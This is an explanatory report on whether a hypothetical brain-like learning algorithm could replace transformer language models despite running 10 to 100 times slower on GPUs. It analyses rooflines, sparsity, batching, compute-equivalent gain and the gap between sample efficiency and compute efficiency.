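# Whether a Far More Efficient Learning Algorithm Could Win Despite Running Poorly on GPUs

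## The argument and the background it needs

Companies train nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. These chips suit the way the systems learn, and designers have spent about a decade improving the fit. The human brain apparently learns differently. Some researchers expect that someone will eventually turn the brain's method, or one like it, into a computer program. That program might need far less computation than today's systems but run badly on today's chips. Whether it could still win depends on whether it would save more computing power than it wasted by running inefficiently.

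### How today's systems learn

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses experience to improve a program's performance. In chess, for example, a programmer can supply games instead of writing the rules of good play by hand, and the algorithm adjusts the program until it plays well.

The learning algorithms behind today's leading systems all adjust neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which loosely resemble nerve cells, joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes on the total after a small adjustment. Training usually starts from random weights. The algorithm runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error,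 and makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over billions or trillions of examples. They don't specify what each layer should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces.

Most leading AI systems use a type of neural network called a transformer. Its distinctive feature is attention, a mechanism that determines how much each word in a passage should count towards the meaning of every other word. A large language model is typically a transformer trained on an immense body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In this report, "the incumbent" means these models together with their training methods, and a "challenger" is any different kind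 of learning algorithm that competes with them.

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on computing power and national strategy, treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 86,400 times 10^15 FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A single chip running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. Developers instead spread the first and largest stage, pre-training,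 over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### Why GPUs favour large dense matrices

GPUs began as chips for drawing computer graphics, which requires doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. An ordinary central processor (CPU) handles complicated sequences of instructions well but does far less in parallel. Neural networks, like graphics, turned out to need many similar small calculations done at once.

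A layer of 1,000 units that receives numbers from 1,000 others has a million weights, which form a table, or matrix, of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. To pass one example through the layer, the chip multiplies this matrix by a list of 1,000 numbers, fetching a million weights from memory and using each one once. If 1,000 examples pass through together, they form a second matrix, and the chip can use each weight 1,000 times after fetching it once. Multiplying two matrices of n rows and n columns takes n³ multiply-and-add steps but only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used n times. Larger matrices therefore let the chip do more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory.

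That matters because GPUs calculate much faster than they fetch data. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating language models on GPUs, gives the standard rule that memory rather than arithmetic limits the speed below a certain amount of arithmetic per byte moved. The gap has also widened. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that on chips from Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the speed of reading from main memory took more than three years to double.

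Nvidia has pushed the specialization further since 2017 by building Tensor Cores, circuits that do only matrix multiplication, into its datacenter GPUs. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle of the chip's clock, a calculation that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Later versions take larger matrices. Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), serves much the same purpose.

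In a dense matrix, every entry takes part in the calculation. An algorithm that uses only a few scattered connections at a time lets the chip reuse little of the data it loads, and leaves much of this circuitry idle.

### What a brain-like algorithm would be

A brain-like algorithm is a learning algorithm that works on the brain's principles, whether or not it imitates neurons in detail. No one has built one with human-level abilities, and there is no agreed theory to build it from. Steven Byrnes studies the brain to help make future brain-like AI safe. According to his *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Dozens of theories try to explain what the layers do, and they contradict one another. Some come with simulations, but Byrnes calls these unimpressive toys. By his standard, if a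 theory were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that sees, talks and does original science.

Comparisons between brains and chips also lack a natural common unit, since brains do not do floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses FLOP/s for such comparisons anyway, but acknowledges that the translation is rough. Any estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP has that uncertainty.

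### Measuring the saving

The usual measure of how much computation a challenger would have to save is compute-equivalent gain, which comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It is how many times less training compute one method needs than another to reach the same performance. If one method needs 10 FLOP to match what another reaches with 100, its gain is 10.

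Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements to finished models, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The method is to train a model with compute C, add the improvement and record the new performance, then estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to perform as well. The gain is C′ divided by C. In the small example, C is 10 and C′ is 100.

The number depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. The number also depends on how well the older method was run. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that seven years of progress had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012,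 by a factor of 44. If AlexNet's makers had stopped after 62 passes through their data, the same calculation would have given a factor of 30.

Most important for a challenger, the gain can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) therefore defines it as a function of compute. Suppose a challenger needs 10 FLOP where the incumbent needs 100, but 50,000 where the incumbent needs 100,000. The challenger's gain has fallen from 10 to 2. It could just as well rise with scale, and a result on a toy problem doesn't show which will happen.

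Compute-equivalent gain counts operations but doesn't measure how quickly a chip performs them. The hardware penalty measures that speed difference. It is the number of useful operations per chip-hour the incumbent achieves, divided by the number the challenger achieves on the same chip. A challenger with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 10 takes as long to train as the incumbent.

### The argument

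In this report, an algorithm wins if it replaces the incumbent as the method behind the leading AI systems. The argument that a more efficient algorithm would win even on chips that suit it poorly has four premises, and each is disputed.

1. A learning algorithm far more efficient than today's is possible. The brain is the existence proof: a single design, compact enough to fit in the human genome, was able to invent farming, science and computers. Against this, the author of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who learn to drive in thirty hours have already had about two decades of what amounts to pre-training.

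2. On current chips such an algorithm would lose a factor of 10 to 100, because little of its work would take the form of large dense matrix multiplication. There are precedents for a bad fit, among them capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that, as Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, recounts, runs reasonably well on CPUs and very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. But Byrnes expects researchers to speed up and parallelize the algorithm while it still looks unimportant, so the loss may be much smaller by the time it counts.

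3. The algorithm's advantage exceeds that loss plus every other handicap, such as immature software and the incumbent's head start. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that early versions will fall well short of the brain, perhaps needing a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts.

4. Someone will find the algorithm and pay to develop it. Research of this kind can be cheap: Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that half of 36 innovations in pre-training could have come from developers with no more than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, though all 36 were improvements to the incumbent. The standard objection, which Byrnes associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that with so much money at stake someone would have found a much better method already.

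Therefore the challenger wins despite the chips.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises, but they are not independent. The less an algorithm loses by running on current chips, the smaller the advantage it needs to win. An algorithm efficient enough to train on a handful of GPUs would not need a rich backer, at least not at first.

A comparison of gain and penalty also leaves out the effects of the chips already in place. One is lock-in, where past investment keeps a technology dominant even if a better one is possible. Software contributes to this. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission, describes Nvidia's programming platform CUDA as the de facto standard for training and running AI. Anyone developing a challenger that CUDA's existing libraries do not support would first have to write new ones. Hardware overhang, however, would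 help a challenger. This is computing power already installed that a new algorithm could use as soon as it appears. It would include the GPUs that companies bought for the incumbent, even if the new algorithm ran on them at a fraction of their proper speed.

### Who expects what

Byrnes takes one of the extreme positions in the debate. He believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a brain-like method to get there instead, probably in 5 to 25 years, and with so little computation that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system. That would be at least a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. If he is right, a 100-fold penalty for running poorly on GPUs would still leave a tenfold margin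 for everything else. He does not defend the estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*, and he acknowledges that few share his view. He estimates that more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

At the other extreme, some expect the incumbent to absorb or outrun any challenger. Byrnes's commenter argues that developers will have a weaker version of the algorithm before the complete one, and will probably combine it with language models because that brings returns sooner. The new method would then look like a continuation of existing trends, perhaps a steeper one. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that the brain owes its efficiency to the way it trains, with a network far larger than its task seems to require and very large adjustments at each step. Developers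 could try that on ordinary neural networks, and if it worked, the incumbent would gain much of the challenger's supposed advantage.

The case for outrunning has two versions, and Byrnes lists both among the objections to his own view. Language models might reach superintelligence before any other method gets started, or they might become good enough at research to discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts both, and adds that the second would not much change his concerns, since the world would still have to deal with the new algorithm.

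## Why an ill-fitting algorithm runs 10 to 100 times slower on a GPU

Three figures from a chip's data sheet are enough for a first estimate of the hardware penalty: the speed of its matrix units, the speed of its ordinary arithmetic units, and its memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second it can read from main memory. Nvidia calls the matrix units Tensor Cores and the ordinary units CUDA cores. CUDA cores add and multiply individual numbers. They can carry out almost any calculation, but they are much slower than Tensor Cores.

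### From the data sheet to the penalty

For the H100, Nvidia lists 67 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) on the ordinary units and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The matrix units reach about 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on dense matrices. That is half the 1,979 TFLOP/s Nvidia lists, which applies only when half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros in a fixed pattern. An algorithm that can't use the matrix units therefore loses a factor of about 15 in speed. If it can make do with 16-bit numbers on the ordinary units, the loss is closer to a factor of 8, according to preliminary figures in Nvidia's white paper on the chip.

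Both factors assume that data reaches the arithmetic units in time. Whether it does depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program carries out for each byte it fetches from main memory. A simple rule called the roofline combines the two limits:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards and then goes flat. On an H100, the slope meets the flat part at about 295 operations per byte, which is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. Even a well-written program can't keep the matrix units busy if it does fewer operations per byte than that.

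A program might use each weight only once, for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the program's intensity is one operation per byte. The H100 can then reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, which is 1/295 of its peak.

The incumbent doesn't reach the peak either. If it gets 30 to 50 percent of the peak, or 297 to 495 TFLOP/s, the penalty for the one-operation program is a factor of 89 to 148, or roughly 100. Some developers get less than 30 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model with Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, reports only 21 percent utilization for pre-training. If the incumbent got 21 percent on an H100, the penalty would be a factor of about 62.

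The table applies the rule to an H100 and compares the result with an incumbent at 40 percent of peak, or 396 TFLOP/s.

| Operations per byte | Limit on ordinary units (TFLOP/s) | Limit on matrix units (TFLOP/s) | Penalty on ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 118 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30 |
| 12 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 67 | 67 | 6 |
| 300 | 67 | 989 | 6 |

The slowdowns from not using the matrix units and from slow memory don't multiply. At one operation per byte, both kinds of unit spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so it makes no difference which kind the program uses. In the table, a 10- to 100-fold penalty corresponds to only about 1 to 12 operations per byte fetched. The table's penalties are best cases, since real programs usually fall short of the roofline. If a challenger reached only 40 percent of the ordinary units' peak, its penalty in the last two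 rows would rise to 15.

For its current Rubin GPU, Nvidia lists 4,000 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit matrix operations, 130 TFLOP/s on the ordinary units, and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Running without the matrix units now reduces peak speed by a factor of 31, up from 15. An algorithm that does one operation per byte of memory traffic would run 62 to 104 times slower than an incumbent at 30 to 50 percent of peak, a slightly smaller penalty than on earlier chips.

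But the same chip reaches 17,500 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. If the incumbent trains in that format at the same utilization and the challenger still needs 16 bits, the penalty at one operation per byte rises to a factor of 273–456. If the challenger can also use 8-bit weights, it fetches half as many bytes and the penalty is 137–228. So the penalty depends partly on how much numerical precision each algorithm needs.

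### Which features of the brain cause it

The brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and only a few neurons are active at any moment. In a program, the missing connections and inactive neurons are zeros, which need no arithmetic. But a GPU applies one instruction to a whole group of numbers at a time, often 32, and it saves work only if every number in the group is zero. In *Collapse or Preserve*, Qin (2026) calculated how often this happens in a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief on-or-off pulses as neurons do. If 90 percent of the units are silent at random, all 32 numbers are zero in only 3 to 4 percent of groups. Checking for those groups takes more time than skipping them saves. Qin tried five ways of exploiting the zeros on an Apple M3 Max chip, and none beat ordinary dense arithmetic by skipping zeros.

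Nvidia's matrix units can speed up sparse matrix multiplication, but *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) explains that this works only for matrices with two zeros in every group of four entries. Natural activity in a network can be more than 90 percent zeros, but it rarely fits that pattern. Even with the regular pattern, *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found that sparse multiplication on those two chips with AMD's own library was at best slightly faster than dense multiplication and usually slower.

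*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports how much an expert team from Sakana AI and Nvidia gained from irregular sparsity. The team trained transformers of up to 2 billion weights with a small penalty on every active unit in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. More than 99 percent of the units' outputs became zero, with almost no loss on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The team then wrote its own H100 code to exploit the zeros. The largest model processed text 20.5 percent faster and trained 21.9 percent faster, partly because the memory savings allowed larger batches. The smallest model trained slightly slower than before.

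Those results allow a rough estimate of the penalty. Of the three matrix multiplications in each feed-forward layer, the code still does the first in full to find out which units are active, and can skip about 99 percent of the other two. If feed-forward layers take 80 percent of all operations, the share Cetin and colleagues give for larger models, and time is proportional to operations, those two multiplications originally took 53 percent of the running time. After a 20.5 percent speedup, they still take about 36 percent of the original running time while doing a hundredth of the work, so each useful operation takes about 70 times as long.

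Direct measurements of sparse multiplication show a similar slowdown. In *Libra*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) timed two existing programs on an H100 and measured 4.1 to 8.5 TFLOP/s on two irregular matrices that suit the matrix units relatively well. An incumbent running at 40 percent of peak would be roughly 40 to 100 times faster, depending on the version of the chip.

Event-driven updates add to the problem. A biological neuron sends a pulse, or spike, to thousands of other neurons only when its input passes a threshold. In a program that works this way, the connections needed next are unpredictable and scattered across memory. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a program that fetches 32 bytes to use 4 of them wastes seven-eighths of its bandwidth. That pushes the intensity below one operation per byte.

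Brains also learn from one experience at a time, whereas the incumbent learns from large batches. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a layer has a matrix of h × h weights and b examples pass through it together. The chip carries out 2h²b operations and, with 16-bit numbers, moves 2h² + 4hb bytes for the weights, inputs and outputs. Dividing one by the other gives

arithmetic intensity = b ÷ (1 + 2b/h)

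With a single example the intensity is about 1. With 16 examples and a wide layer it is about 16, which limits an H100 to 54 TFLOP/s, or 5 percent of peak. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which gives this formula, reports the same problem in practice for systems in which a small part of the network keeps learning while the network processes its input. Earlier versions of these systems updated that part every 16 to 64 tokens and often ran below 5 percent of peak.

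Larger batches solve that problem only if all the examples can share the same weights. In the brain, each connection appears to have its own changing state, such as a trace of how recently it was active. If 1,000 examples pass together through a layer with a million such connections, the program needs a billion traces instead of a million, because each example has its own history, and it uses each trace once. The intensity therefore stays near 1 however large the batch is, so this feature undermines batching, the usual remedy on GPUs, more directly than any other on this list.

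### When more chips don't help

So far the losses have all been losses of throughput. If each chip does a hundredth of the useful work, a company can in principle buy a hundred times as many chips and finish at the same time. That's expensive, but it works. Long chains of steps are different, because each step needs the result of the one before. A simple formula separates the two:

training time = W ÷ (n × R) + S × t

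Here W is the total number of operations, n the number of chips, R the useful speed of each chip, S the number of steps that must run in order, and t the shortest possible time for one step, including communication between chips. Adding chips shrinks the first term but does not shrink the second and can increase it. The hardware penalty is measured in operations per chip-hour, so it may not show this difference.

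The incumbent algorithm also works in steps, since it adjusts its weights after every batch, but its developers can use larger batches and take fewer steps. *Power Lines* (2025), a study of batch size in language-model training, describes this as accepting some extra operations in return for a shorter run. Developers can't do this with an algorithm that must learn from each experience before it moves on to the next.

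*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. In the best earlier GPU result, a single gaming card ran the model at 3.7 times real time. Four IPUs, Graphcore chips that place fast memory beside every processor core, ran it at 22.7 times real time. With eight IPUs, the highest speed fell to 15.6 times real time. On four chips, each thread of the program had an average of only 2.7 active connections to process per step. Doubling the number of chips left each with even less work, but they still had to exchange spikes and wait for one another at every step.

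Counted per chip, the IPUs were only about 1.5 times as fast as the GPU. Most of their advantage came from finishing each time step sooner. This matters if an algorithm has to learn from many years of experience. Thirty years of experience would take 16 months on the IPUs, at 22.7 times real time, and about eight years on the GPU, and a larger budget would not shorten either. The wait might be shorter if the algorithm did not need time steps as fine as a tenth of a millisecond, or if many copies could learn at once and pool what they learned. Developers routinely do such pooling with the incumbent algorithm by averaging the weight adjustments from thousands of chips. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would allow it.

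The GPU result also suggests that a 100-fold penalty is too low for a literal simulation of neurons. A patch of cortex this size produces up to about a billion synaptic events (single spikes arriving at single connections) per second, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). The GPU ran the simulation 3.7 times as fast as real time, so it handled fewer than 4 billion events per second. Even if each event took ten operations, that would be less than a thousandth of what the chip's arithmetic units can do. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPU, because one small circuit doesn't fill it and running many side by side would use more of its capacity.

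### What better code can recover

Part of the measured slowdown comes from immature software. Shi and colleagues sent the denser parts of each matrix to the matrix units and the scattered parts to the ordinary units, and their program ran about three times faster on average than a leading earlier one. In *SpikON* (2026), a redesigned training procedure for spiking networks raised throughput by a factor of 1.7 on the same small M4 GPU. Gains of this size would reduce a 100-fold slowdown to about 30-fold or 60-fold.

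Fast GPU routines have usually taken a lot of skilled work to write. Qin's own hand-written code for the Apple chip ran more than 100 times slower than Apple's standard routines, which have had years of tuning. Automatic tools are reducing this work. One hand-written program for sparse multiplication takes about 2,000 lines of code. The compiler in *Insum* (2025) generates a slightly faster one from a single mathematical expression, and its code runs 1.2 times as fast as Nvidia's own library on average.

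AI systems that write GPU code could take this further, and a team with a promising algorithm might no longer need specialists of the kind Nvidia employs. We can only guess how much speed these systems would recover on an algorithm that nobody has written, but the roofline sets a bound. If a program runs at a fifth of its roofline limit, perfect code makes it five times faster. If it already runs at the limit, neither people nor AI can make it faster without changing how much data it moves. The programs that Shi and colleagues tested had room to improve, because they read less than half a terabyte per second from memory, well below what an H100 can deliver. But for an algorithm limited to one operation per byte, better code alone can't bring the penalty much below a factor of 100.

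Changing an algorithm can make it run better on a GPU. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that researchers routinely recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications to benefit from existing chips and software. They suggest that AI could search for algorithms and hardware that work well together, which would be a larger change than tuning code. They also warn that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be expressed as matrix multiplications.

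Zhang and colleagues made such a change by updating their learning component once every 2,048 tokens or more, up to a million, instead of every few dozen. Utilization rose to as much as 70 percent on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, with a few dozen lines of ordinary code, and their language models still performed competitively. However, the component ignores the order of tokens within each chunk, so the team added attention to restore it, which made the algorithm more like the standard transformer.

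Some brain-like rules may be easier to convert into matrix multiplications. In the simplest version of Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The change to each weight is the product of two activity levels, and summing those changes over a batch is a matrix multiplication. A rule that tracks a complicated history for each connection can't be converted this way.

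Sparsity can also be made regular by fixing the number of non-zero entries in every group. *NM-SpMM* (2025) tested such matrices on three GPUs. On the most favourable one, matrices with 50 percent zeros ran 1.8 times faster than dense ones, and matrices with 87.5 percent zeros ran 6.3 times faster. The theoretical limits are 2 and 8, so this GPU achieved most of the possible speedup.

### Does a silicon version need the sparsity?

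Perhaps engineers shouldn't copy the brain's sparsity. Spikes use energy and connections take up space, so evolution had reasons to limit both that may have nothing to do with learning. Engineers could write a zero for each missing connection and run the whole network as dense matrices, since a GPU multiplies by zero as fast as by any other number.

The 77,000 neurons in the square millimetre of cortex could form about 5.9 billion connections, but only 300 million, or 5 percent, exist. Filling the gaps with zeros makes the computation dense but requires 20 times as many operations. If irregular operations run 70 times slower than dense ones, as in the estimate from the sparse transformers, the dense version is still 3.5 times faster.

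Silent neurons make a dense program waste far more work than missing connections do. The spike counts reported by Schöfmann and colleagues imply that only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in any tenth of a millisecond. Those 25 spikes reach roughly 96,000 connections, while a dense program would process all 5.9 billion possible connections, some 60,000 times as many. No plausible hardware penalty would justify that much extra work. The dense version makes sense only if it replaces individual spikes with something coarser, such as each neuron's average activity over a longer period.

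Qin's experiments offer early evidence of when merging time steps is safe. For still images converted into streams of random spikes, Qin merged 16 time steps into one dense operation. The network ran 13.8 times faster on handwritten digits, and its accuracy rose from 97.2 to 98.8 percent because merging averaged out the noise. For recordings of hand gestures, where the timing of the spikes carries information about the motion, merging just two steps cut accuracy from 96.3 to 91.3 percent. A variant that kept the timing reached 95.1 percent but was only 1.2 times faster. These results come from a single-author preprint on small networks trained by gradient descent, so they don't show what the brain's learning method requires. Most of the slowdown on GPUs will remain if that method needs precise timing, but much of it could disappear if timing is mainly the brain's way of saving energy.

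A dense version would also look less efficient on paper. Suppose a challenger has a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 when its designers count only the connections that exist, and a penalty of 70. Its net advantage is about 14. If the designers fill in the missing 95 percent of connections with zeros and count those operations too, the gain falls to 50, but the penalty falls to about 1, so the net advantage rises to about 50. Combining the sparse version's gain with the dense version's penalty would wrongly give a net advantage of 1,000.

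## Why learning from less data is not the same as learning with less computation

A challenger that runs each operation more slowly on GPUs has to make up for it by needing fewer operations. Learning from less data doesn't guarantee that, because it may do more computation on each example. A student who works through one textbook ten times may spend more hours studying than one who reads five textbooks once. People learn from far less data than the incumbent does, and many take this as a sign that a much better algorithm must exist, but it doesn't show that such an algorithm would need less computation.

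### Two kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given performance. Compute efficiency is how few operations it needs to reach the same performance. The work done on each example connects the two:

compute-equivalent gain = data saving ÷ extra work per example

The challenger's gain is its data saving (how many times fewer examples it needs than the incumbent) divided by its extra work (how many times more operations it performs on each example). If it needs 1,000 times less data but does 100 times more work per example, its gain is 10, so it needs a tenth of the incumbent's computation. If it needs 1,000 times less data but does 10,000 times more work per example, its gain is 0.1, so it needs ten times the incumbent's computation.

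The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could be producing the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. The method drops every program that doesn't match the data so far and predicts what comes next from a weighted average of the rest.

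Solomonoff induction, which predicts by a weighted vote among programs, needs very little data but unlimited computation. Suppose a deterministic program 1,000 bits long generates the data. Each time the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half of the remaining weight, and they are eliminated. The true program starts with a weight of 2^-1000 and is never eliminated, so the total weight can halve at most 1,000 times. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continues. But there are about 10^301 programs of that length alone, and no computer can work out in general which programs will ever produce an output.

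### What training costs and what it achieves

For the incumbent, a simple formula gives the computation:

training compute ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights, or parameters, in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats. To process a token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N per token. Training on the same text ten times therefore takes ten times as much computation as training on it once, although the amount of data is the same.

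A second formula relates N and D to performance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

loss = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. No model can get a loss below F, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as the network grows, and the data term, B/D^β, shrinks as it trains on more tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the team fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest at roughly 20 training tokens per weight.

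The Chinchilla recipe assumes that developers can always get more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what developers should do if they can't. They note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. To simulate a shortage, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation.

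Repeating the text or enlarging the network eventually stopped helping, because the models began to memorize their training text. The lowest loss this way was 3.75. The team then raised weight decay, a standard setting that discourages memorization by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss kept falling as the networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Finally, they trained several networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. The estimated limit for this method, called an ensemble, was 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that.

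The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. The best ensemble the team trained, five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, achieved 3.75. The trend continued up to 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text that leading developers use.

The two formulas give a rough estimate of the extra computation. One ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million weights, reached a loss of 3.32. Kim and colleagues found that 16 passes through the text worked best for a single network of that size. If each member made at least that many, the ensemble took at least 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. According to the Chinchilla formula, a developer with plenty of fresh text could reach the same loss with about 110 million weights, 3 billion tokens and 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The ensemble therefore used about a fifteenth of the data and at least 20 times the computation, a compute-equivalent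 gain of 0.05 or less. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently.

Sometimes data efficiency and compute efficiency improve together. When the team applied its methods to an existing model that was learning mathematics, smaller batches alone raised its average test score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent on the same 4 billion tokens. Samuel Knoche's LessWrong essay on dissolving the sample efficiency gap gives another example. After researchers trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Knoche expects such easy gains to run out, after which developers will have to use more computation to save data.

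### Learning from imagined experience

The same trade is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a program on 26 Atari video games with only about two hours of play per game. The program learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Before acting, it tries out sequences of moves in this model and picks the most promising. It also reviews old games with its latest model to draw better lessons from them. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

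It still lost to the human in 11 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored about 100 points, while the human scored nearly 70,000. Simulating moves doesn't help much if the program has never come across a reward.

All this imagining takes computation, and the amount varies a lot between methods. On a set of simulated control tasks, the program considered 32 imagined states for each decision. A rival called TD-MPC2 needed 9,216, or 288 times as many, to reach similar scores with the same amount of real practice.

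Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further and removed practice in the real game altogether. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It first trained on recordings of people playing until it could predict the next video frame from the player's actions. Then it practised inside its own predictions, with a second learned component supplying the rewards.

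Dreamer 4 beat an earlier OpenAI program using 100 times less data, but it had to run its large transformer four times for every imagined frame, and training it took at least 256 of Google's TPUs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that did play the real game. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes.

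### How much data does a person need?

By age 12, a child has heard or read about 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Developers of leading open models report training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as many. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) counts 200 million tokens by adulthood and puts the ratio at close to a million.

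Knoche argues that most of this gap isn't evidence of a better algorithm. His first explanation is prior knowledge, as in his point about learner drivers. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize ladders, keys or enemies. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2.

Much of that knowledge comes from earlier in life, but some may come from evolution. Patel doubts that evolution could have supplied much of it directly, because the human genome's roughly 3 billion letters hold less than a gigabyte of information, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He argues that evolution could have supplied good learning rules and drives, but not a trained network. He adds that even after pre-training, when models already know a lot, they need far more teaching than people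 do. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A partial answer, from Knoche's essay, is that today's models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. However, they don't keep what they have learned after the session ends.

A child also sees, hears and touches. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes by the age of 12, about 15 times the information in the largest open text collections. Patel converts sensory experience into tokens and estimates that a person takes in only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than a leading model is trained on. The estimates differ because most of what we see is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it to count.

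Byrnes replied in the comments on Knoche's essay that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. He concluded that vision can't be what makes people learn so well, even though by his estimate it makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* notes, however, that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to reason about new problems is often normal. Even so, it's hard to see how the gap could depend on visual data if people can do without it.

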